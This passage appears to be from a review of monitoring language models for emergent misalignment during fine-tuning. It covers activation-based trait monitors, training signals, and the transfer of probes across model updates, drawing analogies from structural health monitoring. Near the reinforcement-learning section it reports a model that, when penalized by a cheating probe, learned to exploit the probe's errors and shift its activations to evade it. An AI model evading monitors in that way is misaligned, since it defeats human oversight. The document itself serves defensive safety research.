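The headline figures depend on the choice of regressor. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. On the calibration data, all three regressors had nearly the same accuracy, between 70.5% and 71.7%, and gradient boosting was somewhat better at ranking checkpoints by danger, so a developer could reasonably have chosen it and received 29 false alarms instead of 5. Nghiem and colleagues report all three, but a fair summary is that the monitor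 misses about 2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flags between 2% and 12% of safe ones.

### Do the traits matter?

Seven directions for qualities such as formality and humour did no better than the size of the shift, and neither did seven random directions, even though seven numbers carry more information than one. Each set missed more than a third of the dangerous checkpoints.

Fewer traits can be enough if they are the right ones. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together produced the same errors as all seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues had chosen harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking because that trio had the best worst-case result on the calibration data, but it missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. When they looked for the best three traits for Llama, Mistral and Qwen separately, no trait appeared in all three sets. Keeping all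 seven adds little computation, since each extra trait requires only one more multiplication of two lists of numbers per reading.

### Harmless answers to the same prompts

The extreme-sports pairs are matched controls that test whether the monitor responds to harm or only to fine-tuning. In each pair, one copy of the model was fine-tuned on 1,000 reckless stories and the other on 1,000 safety-conscious ones. Four models, two story types and three seeds gave 24 runs.

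Harmless training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, Qwen's 65% as far, and Mistral's and Gemma's about a third as far. At the end of training, the copies trained on reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, while the other copies did so less than 0.5% of the time.

The monitor mostly distinguished dangerous training from harmless training. For Llama, it predicted a rate of 16.3% after dangerous training, compared with a measured 22.2%, and 3.4% after harmless training, compared with a measured zero. It predicted some harm from harmless drift, but not enough to raise an alarm. Across all checkpoints, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. It performed worst on Qwen, where dangerous training had only a mild effect and the monitor missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints.

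All six misses had measured rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, where the label is unreliable. A checkpoint is labelled safe if four of its 72 answers are misaligned and dangerous if five are. A model with a true rate of 7% would give four or fewer misaligned answers, and so be labelled safe, about 43% of the time. Some of the monitor's errors are therefore probably errors in the label, and some of its correct answers near the boundary are probably luck. More test questions per checkpoint would settle this, but would take more compute.

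### Leaving harmful data out of the calibration

Two of the three test datasets and one of the calibration datasets contain bad advice. How much the monitor depends on this similarity varies greatly between models. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted the monitor without any harmful advice, its overall miss rate was 7.6%, mostly because of Qwen, where it was 32%. The rates for the other models were 1% to 7%. When they also removed extreme sports, the overall miss rate was 68%, with 100% for Llama, Qwen and Gemma but 1.9% for Mistral.

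The calibration data explain the collapse. Without advice or extreme sports, they contained 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, 3 for Llama, and none for Qwen or Gemma. A random forest predicts by averaging rates it has seen, so if no calibration checkpoint exceeded 6%, no prediction can either, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm whatever the activations are. A 100% miss rate was therefore guaranteed for Qwen and Gemma, and it is no evidence about whether the trait directions would respond to an unfamiliar kind of harm.

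Mistral is the more informative case because its dangerous examples came from insecure code and compliance with harmful requests, yet the monitor still recognized harmful advice. So a developer may not need an example of every kind of harm, but does need examples severe enough to cross the threshold, and would be wise to count them before relying on the monitor. Nobody has shown that one well-behaved model out of four is typical. Nghiem and colleagues treat the number of dangerous examples as an important part of the explanation, but don't claim it is the whole explanation.

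### How much warning the monitor gives

If activations change before behaviour does, the monitor could warn a developer while the model is still safe. Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In four of those 24, the alarm came before the measured rate first crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4, with a range from 10 steps late to 20 steps early.

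Some combinations of model and data did better. On risky financial advice, the alarm for Llama came 10 steps, or one reading, early on average, while the alarms for Mistral and Gemma gave no lead. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, and none from the 12 runs that stayed harmless, so one could count them as early warnings.

Nghiem and colleagues trained the regressor to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a median lead of zero is expected. They could have used the same data to train it to predict the rate 10 or 20 steps later, but they do not report trying this. Readings taken 10 steps apart also cannot reveal a shorter lead, and noise in the 72 answers makes it harder to tell when behaviour crosses the threshold.

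For now, the monitor is a screening test that takes less computation than the behavioural test. The behavioural test requires the model to write 72 answers of up to 600 tokens each, and GPT-4o to judge each answer twice. The monitor only requires the model to process 115 prompts, without generating any text. A developer could run the monitor every 10 training steps and run the behavioural test only when the monitor raises an alarm.

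### Training loss and task progress

Training loss is easy to monitor because the training software already records it. The loss for one word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, show that the loss can fall steadily while the model keeps getting the answer wrong. They fine-tuned models to complete sentences with a word that has a close alternative, such as "shame" rather than "guilt". Suppose the probability of "shame", the correct word, rises from 10% to 20% while that of "guilt" rises from 15% to 30%. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model still gives "guilt" a higher probability.

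Their test covers only ten hand-picked sentences and is unrelated to misalignment. But the loss is even less informative about harm, since it falls whether the training data are harmful or harmless and does not measure the model's answers on other subjects.

A developer might still be able to use progress on the task to decide when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds tested, and three more became misaligned with one seed. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint.

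Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping early. This is probably right for many runs, but developers would find it hard to know when to stop without a separate test of alignment. The last safe checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of about 40, and two runs of the same Qwen model differed by 12 steps. In one of those runs, the model had learned only 75% of the task at its last safe checkpoint, so stopping at 90% would have been too late. Schreiber and Goldstein also identified the safe checkpoints afterwards, by testing every saved one. They counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the control, so a safe checkpoint could still have differed slightly.

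Harm may also be harder to separate from the task when the two are similar. In medical fine-tuning, early stopping prevented a wider loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases. None of the smaller models in the insecure-code study became consistently misaligned, but Nghiem and colleagues produced many dangerous checkpoints in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by training them on bad advice. The type of data probably explains much of the difference.

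### Gradients

The gradient lists, for each trainable weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient norm is the length of this list as a vector, and a spike in it means that the loss on the current training data has suddenly become much more sensitive to changes in the weights. Like the loss, the norm can be tracked during training with almost no extra computation.

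Turner and colleagues (2025), who created the medical dataset that Kaplan used, reported such a spike when a model abruptly became misaligned. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the behaviour changes after the gradient norm peaks. A peak that reliably came first would be a useful warning, but the gradient norm can also jump for harmless reasons, such as a change of dataset.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the spike. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then prudent advice, then risky advice again. The norm jumped whenever the data changed. They saw only one other spike, near step 200, and considered it spurious. The norm was lower overall during prudent training, so it might help distinguish harmful data from harmless data. But the model had already been trained to behave well, so the norm may have been lower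 because prudent advice resembled that earlier training.

Gradients may be more useful for finding the cause of an alarm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the gradient of each training example with the gradients of harmful answers the model gave after fine-tuning. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example should make those answers more likely. This similarity alone identified insecure-code examples with an AUC of 0.865 in Mistral but only 0.604 in Qwen (0.5 is chance). The method cannot raise the first alarm because it needs harmful answers to compare with.

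### Sudden turns in the weights

Turner and colleagues also looked for a sudden change of direction in the weights. They used a very small LoRA adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by the product of two lists of numbers. One can follow either list, v, through training and measure how sharply its path bends at step t:

c(t) = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

If the path is straight, the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of vₜ, so c is −1. If v moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the path turns at a right angle and c is 0. If the path doubles back, c is +1. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn at about the time the model became misaligned.

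Rao and colleagues found a turn in the measure near step 200 of the first risky phase, but no matching change in misalignment. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. They conclude that the measure probably adds little to a behavioural test.

Their evidence on the first phase is weaker than this suggests. They seem to compare the turn in the smallest adapter with misalignment scores from a larger one, and the two need not change at the same step. The repeated swings in the later phases are a bigger problem, since a monitor that responds equally to harm and repair would be little use. Still, both studies used a narrow set-up. The formula also needs the weights from five steps later, so even a perfect signal would arrive slightly late.

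In Rao and colleagues' experiments, 40 prudent examples at first seemed to fix the misaligned model, and further risky training no longer harmed it. But the prudent answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A control dataset should therefore match the real one in length as well as subject.

### Order parameters

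Physicists describe an abrupt change of state with an order parameter, a single quantity that distinguishes the states. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of water, whose density changes sharply at the boiling point. Choosing the quantity takes judgement, as does choosing a feature in structural monitoring.

Arnold and Lörch applied the idea to emergent misalignment by measuring several aspects of a model's answers during fine-tuning, each with its own order parameter. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in that study and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An alarm based on the total change in a model's answers would therefore respond mostly to style. It might go off early, but it would also go off during harmless fine-tuning that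 changes style in the same way.

A jump in behaviour does not require a jump inside the model. When a model chooses between two words, the probability of the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

where g is the difference between the scores it gives them. If g rises steadily from −6 to 6, p rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, and about three-quarters of the increase occurs while g is between −2 and 2. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni found sharp jumps of this sort in their near-synonym experiments. The jumps persisted when they froze the lists of numbers that represent words, which ruled out a sudden rearrangement of those lists and left the conversion of scores into probabilities as the source.

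Nobody has shown that misalignment arises in the same way. If it does, the activations should shift steadily before the behaviour changes, and a monitor should be able to give some warning. The lead times above show little sign of this, at least with readings 10 steps apart.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a given point. Take a model with a single weight w and a loss of w², whose minimum is at zero. The loss is below 0.01 over a range 0.2 wide, and below 0.0001 over a range 0.02 wide, so the range shrinks tenfold. If the loss is w⁴, the basin is flatter, and the range shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2. In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

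ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A low value means that many small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, which suggests a simpler solution.

Nobody can calculate this volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from a checkpoint and take many noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the weights nearby. A larger average rise in the loss gives a higher estimate.

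In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the plateaus in the coefficient's curve to divide training into five stages, most of which matched recognizable changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. Similar stages appeared with other random seeds.

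The coefficient has therefore been informative about ordinary learning in very small models. The study did not look for misalignment, and it found the plateaus by smoothing the whole curve after training. A monitor would have to detect a plateau during training, without the later part of the curve.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its actions instead of giving it answers to copy. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor only during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies answers, and left open whether it would work during reinforcement learning. For their reward-hacking monitor, Wilhelm and colleagues also used models that had learned to cheat from written examples rather than from rewards.

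Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, applied the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning in a toy grid world, where a simulated mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition the coefficient rose quickly, while the regret, the gap between the mouse's reward and the best possible reward, fell.

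The rises in the coefficient accompanied improvement, so a rise does not indicate harm. In the final stage, the coefficient also fell gradually in every run while the mouse's behaviour stayed practically the same. At best, a developer could use the coefficient to decide when to look more closely.

A mouse that always runs to the corner looks competent as long as the cheese is in the corner. Simpler strategies had lower coefficients, so an unexpectedly low value might help developers detect such a shortcut, but they would need to know what value to expect from the right strategy. The researchers could check all 14,520 possible placements of the mouse and cheese, but developers can't check every possible input to a language model.

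Using a monitor's output as part of the reward can make the monitor less reliable. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a model that was penalized when a probe detected it cheating. The model learned to exploit the probe's mistakes and later shifted its activations to evade the probe.

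## Reusing a calibrated monitor on a different model

Calibrating the trait-space monitor took thousands of scored answers for each model. A developer who releases a new version every few months would rather reuse the old calibration than repeat that work. Engineers have a stronger reason to reuse data because most structures have no record of damage. In the early 2020s, some engineers began monitoring structures as populations.

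### Borrowing damage data from another structure

Population-based monitoring uses data from a structure with recorded damage (the source) to interpret readings from a structure with no such record (the target). Farrar and colleagues distinguish homogeneous populations, whose structures are nominally identical, from heterogeneous ones, which contain different designs. A wind farm with a single model of turbine is homogeneous, but differences in manufacture or surroundings can still be large enough that a classifier trained on one turbine fails on another. In a heterogeneous population, the engineer first has to find a source similar enough to the target.

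To measure similarity, engineers represent each structure as a graph. Each main component becomes a node, which can include a list of dimensions and material properties, and a link joins two nodes if their components are connected. The similarity score is based on the largest piece that two graphs have in common, and runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical).

The first major test on real structures used eight bridges: two beam-and-slab, two truss, two suspension, one arch and one cable-stayed. The three matching pairs scored high and all other pairs scored low. Farrar and colleagues call the results excellent, but an engineer could have identified the matching pairs by sight. The test did not address the harder question of whether damage data will transfer between structures that score high. Other studies they cite successfully transferred data between two real bridges and between the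 wings of two aircraft models.

### Aligning the data

Even similar bridges vibrate at different frequencies, so the engineer has to put their readings on a common scale, a process called domain adaptation. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies and describes two main approaches. Statistical alignment adjusts the features until their distributions match, for example by matching their covariances. Adversarial alignment trains one network to extract features and another to identify which structure they came from, until the second network can no longer distinguish the structures. Statistical alignment is more common, which Zhang and Liang attribute to its interpretability.

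A simple version of statistical alignment transfers a limit from one bridge to another by expressing it in standard deviations from the healthy average. Suppose the frequency of healthy bridge A averages 2.50 Hz with a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz, and known damage lowers it to 2.40 Hz. A limit halfway between, at 2.45 Hz, is 2.5 standard deviations below the healthy average. Healthy bridge B averages 4.00 Hz with a standard deviation of 0.04 Hz, so its equivalent limit is 3.90 Hz. This works if damage lowers both frequencies by a similar number of standard deviations, which nobody can check on B until it is damaged.

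Alignment gives the wrong limit if the two datasets contain different proportions of damaged readings. Suppose half of A's readings come from the damaged bridge and all of B's are healthy. A's overall average is then 2.45 Hz, the same as its limit. Matching the overall averages sets B's limit at 4.00 Hz, so about half of B's healthy readings are classified as damaged.

Engineers call it negative transfer when borrowed data make a monitor worse. According to *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023), in the mildest case the monitor confuses two healthy conditions, such as normal and cold weather, and in the worst case it misses damage that leads to a catastrophic failure.

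*Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (Hughes, Poole and colleagues, 2023) aims to predict negative transfer before it happens. It defines the value of a transfer as the expected benefit of decisions made with it minus the expected benefit of decisions made without it. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 unit and a missed case of damage a loss of 100. If a transfer cuts false alarms from 20 to 5 but raises misses from 1 to 3, total errors fall from 21 to 8, but total loss rises from 120 to 305.

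To forecast this value, Hughes and colleagues simulated 20 structures, each a chain of ten masses with extra connections to the ground at random points. They ran trial transfers between pairs of structures, then fitted a regression that predicts the quality of a transfer from how similar the two structures' mode shapes are. This was an easy test of the method because all 20 structures were variations on one design.

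Transfer between very different structures is harder. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of intermediate computer models to transfer from a simplified bridge to a simplified aeroplane, and reports that transfer sometimes helped. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning would give an AI developer a similar ready-made chain, though this use is only a suggestion.

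### Wind farms and bridges in AI

Fine-tuned copies of one base model resemble turbines of the same design in a wind farm. They have the same layers and number of activations, and they started from the same weights. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a model to play different characters and trained a new probe on each. The new probes were nearly parallel to the original, with a cosine of about 0.97. Even so, swapping the original probe for a new one moved the average score by 0.40, slightly more than fine-tuning the model did (0.32). A threshold set on the old scores might therefore not have carried over, even though the probe's direction barely changed.

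Models with different architectures are more like different types of bridge. One may have 3,584 activations per layer and another 4,096, and the tenth activation in one has no relation to the tenth in the other. A direction from one model therefore can't be used in another without some kind of mapping. Trait directions avoid this problem because the developer can extract directions for honesty, harmlessness and the other traits separately in each model. Both models then produce scores for the same seven traits, and only the regressor has to transfer. This resembles domain adaptation, although Nghiem and colleagues do not present it that way.

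### The trait-space monitor in new settings

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, then tested it on three changes of this kind. The first was full fine-tuning of the same models, which changes all the weights. The second was a move from the original models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, to two with 14 billion, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed.

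| Regressor and treatment | Full fine-tuning | Qwen 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, reused unchanged | 21.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest, best possible threshold | 8.9% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Random forest, refitted on the new model | Not reported | 16.4% | 0% |
| Linear regression, reused unchanged | 31.2% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Linear regression, best possible threshold | 8.1% | 18.2% | 0% |
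| Linear regression, refitted on the new model | Not reported | 30.9% | 0% |

Under full fine-tuning, the random forest still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.93, down from 0.99, but its predictions were too low. Activations drifted gradually over about 60 steps with LoRA but reached their full shift within 10 steps of full fine-tuning, so the same amount of drift no longer corresponded to the same amount of harm. The best threshold fell from a predicted misalignment rate of 6% to 3.5%. Nghiem and colleagues found this threshold using the test labels, so a developer without labelled runs would probably do somewhat worse.

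On Qwen 14B, the random forest never raised a correct alarm. Lowering its threshold helped, but it still missed more than a third of the dangerous checkpoints, so the threshold was not the only problem. The forest probably transferred poorly because it splits its inputs at hard cut-offs learned from the original models, whereas a linear model's predictions change gradually. The linear version transferred much better, even though it had been the least accurate of the three regressors on the original models and the forest had been the most accurate.

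Surprisingly, the monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint on Phi-4, even though the calibration models included a smaller Qwen but no Phi. It also wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe checkpoints with the random forest and 14.7% with the linear version. We can't tell from two models what makes transfer succeed, but the results show that belonging to the same family does not guarantee it.

The third change was to start from a model that was already misaligned before fine-tuning. The monitor calibrated on clean models then never raised an alarm, at any threshold from 5% to 30%. The recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous, at thresholds up to 15%. The best compromise was a threshold of about 22%, where it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 10%, but this threshold counts a checkpoint with 20% misaligned answers as safe. The monitor uses the starting model as its baseline, so measuring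 from a clean ancestor instead might help, if the developer has kept one.

### Whether a fixed probe survives an update

A probe has fewer parts to transfer than the trait-space monitor. In 2026, several researchers tested what happens when a developer updates the model without changing the probe.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two models and applied them after 12 kinds of update. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases after quantization, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least that much AUC, compared with 8% of the probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

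*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main set of prompts.

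The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. Probes for other subjects may be more fragile.

Neither result establishes that the alarm threshold still holds after an update. The AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this across 16 public updates. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then left it fixed. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one, while the AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

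The false positive rate rose most, from 1.0% to 15.1%, when a base version of Mistral 7B became a chat model. The one large decrease in that rate, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, is more worrying. The share of harmful prompts detected also fell, from 74% to 37%, but a developer tracking only false positives would have seen an improvement.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. The reset does not make the probe better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On the updated base Mistral, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

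### Mapping activations back

If the ranking has deteriorated, a developer can try domain adaptation on the activations. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 probes tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them, while maps fitted on shuffled pairs failed. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the typical recovery was nearly complete.

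Duan's conclusion that the repaired probes needed no further calibration holds only for ranking. When Shire and Kim used similar maps, the AUC stayed high, but one type of map left the false positive rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. The threshold therefore has to be reset after the mapping.

Shire and Kim also found a clear case of negative transfer. They trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, after rescaling each activation by its average and spread. When they recalculated those averages and spreads from traffic that was 99% harmless, the false positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target, and in eight of nine comparisons the result was worse than making no correction. The same error occurred in the two-bridge example, where the datasets contained different shares of damage. Recalculating from a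 balanced set of prompts mostly worked.

### Predicting transfer in advance

An AI equivalent of the bridge graphs would tell a developer beforehand whether a monitor will transfer. None of the obvious candidates does so reliably:

- Family resemblance failed on Qwen 14B and Phi-4.
- The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC in Tsatsos's tests.
- The direction of drift was almost the same under LoRA and full fine-tuning, with a median cosine of 0.98 on the harmful datasets, yet the monitor missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
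- Centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same prompts, was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer Shire and Kim compared between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The false positive rate still roughly tripled.

Such measures describe the whole activation space, whereas a probe uses only one direction in it. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 steps, the average activations had moved 29 units with the general instructions and 51 with the safety data, both almost at right angles to the probe's direction. The movement along that direction, which is each distance multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the probe, was about 0.04 units for general instructions and 2.1 for safety data. At the worst layer, the false positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after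 the safety training.

Duan had some success predicting which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before testing the updated model. For a type of update the predictor had not been trained on, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for a table of past averages. For an unfamiliar model, the predictor was barely better than the table (0.67 against 0.64), and that comparison is weak because the study included only two models. Such predictions could help a developer decide which probes to check first.

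Developers need a forecast less than engineers do, however, because they can test the monitor on the new model before releasing it. Shire and Kim's most useful check does this with stored harmless prompts. It takes the average μ and standard deviation σ of their scores under the new model, and estimates the false positive rate at the old threshold T as

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Suppose the old scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with T at 2.33, so that 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it. If the update raises the average to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated share above T becomes 4.8%. Shire and Kim raised a warning whenever the estimate at least doubled or halved. This caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much, and gave a false warning in 10% of the others. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well.

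### When to reuse, reset or recalibrate

These results suggest a procedure for handling a probe after any model update. Its cut-offs come from Duan and from Shire and Kim, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Before release, run about 1,000 stored harmless prompts and a few hundred labelled harmful ones through the new version. Use the same prompts each time.
2. Reuse the probe and threshold if the false positive rate is between half and twice its old value, the AUC has fallen by less than 0.05, and the probe still catches about as many harmful prompts as before.
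3. If the AUC has held but either error rate has moved, reset the threshold on the harmless prompts, then measure the miss rate again.
4. If the AUC has fallen further, map the new activations onto the old ones and reset the threshold. Retrain the probe if that is not enough.
5. For a new architecture, train a new probe.

The trait-space monitor evaluates whole checkpoints, so it needs harmless fine-tuning runs instead of harmless prompts. Under full fine-tuning, the random forest flagged no safe checkpoints at its old threshold. A developer could have learned this from harmless runs alone and taken it as a sign that the threshold could be lowered. But the forest also flagged no safe checkpoints on Qwen 14B, where no threshold would have worked. Only harmful runs on the new model can show whether lowering the threshold would help, so a developer who changes the model's size or architecture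 should do a few before trusting the monitor.
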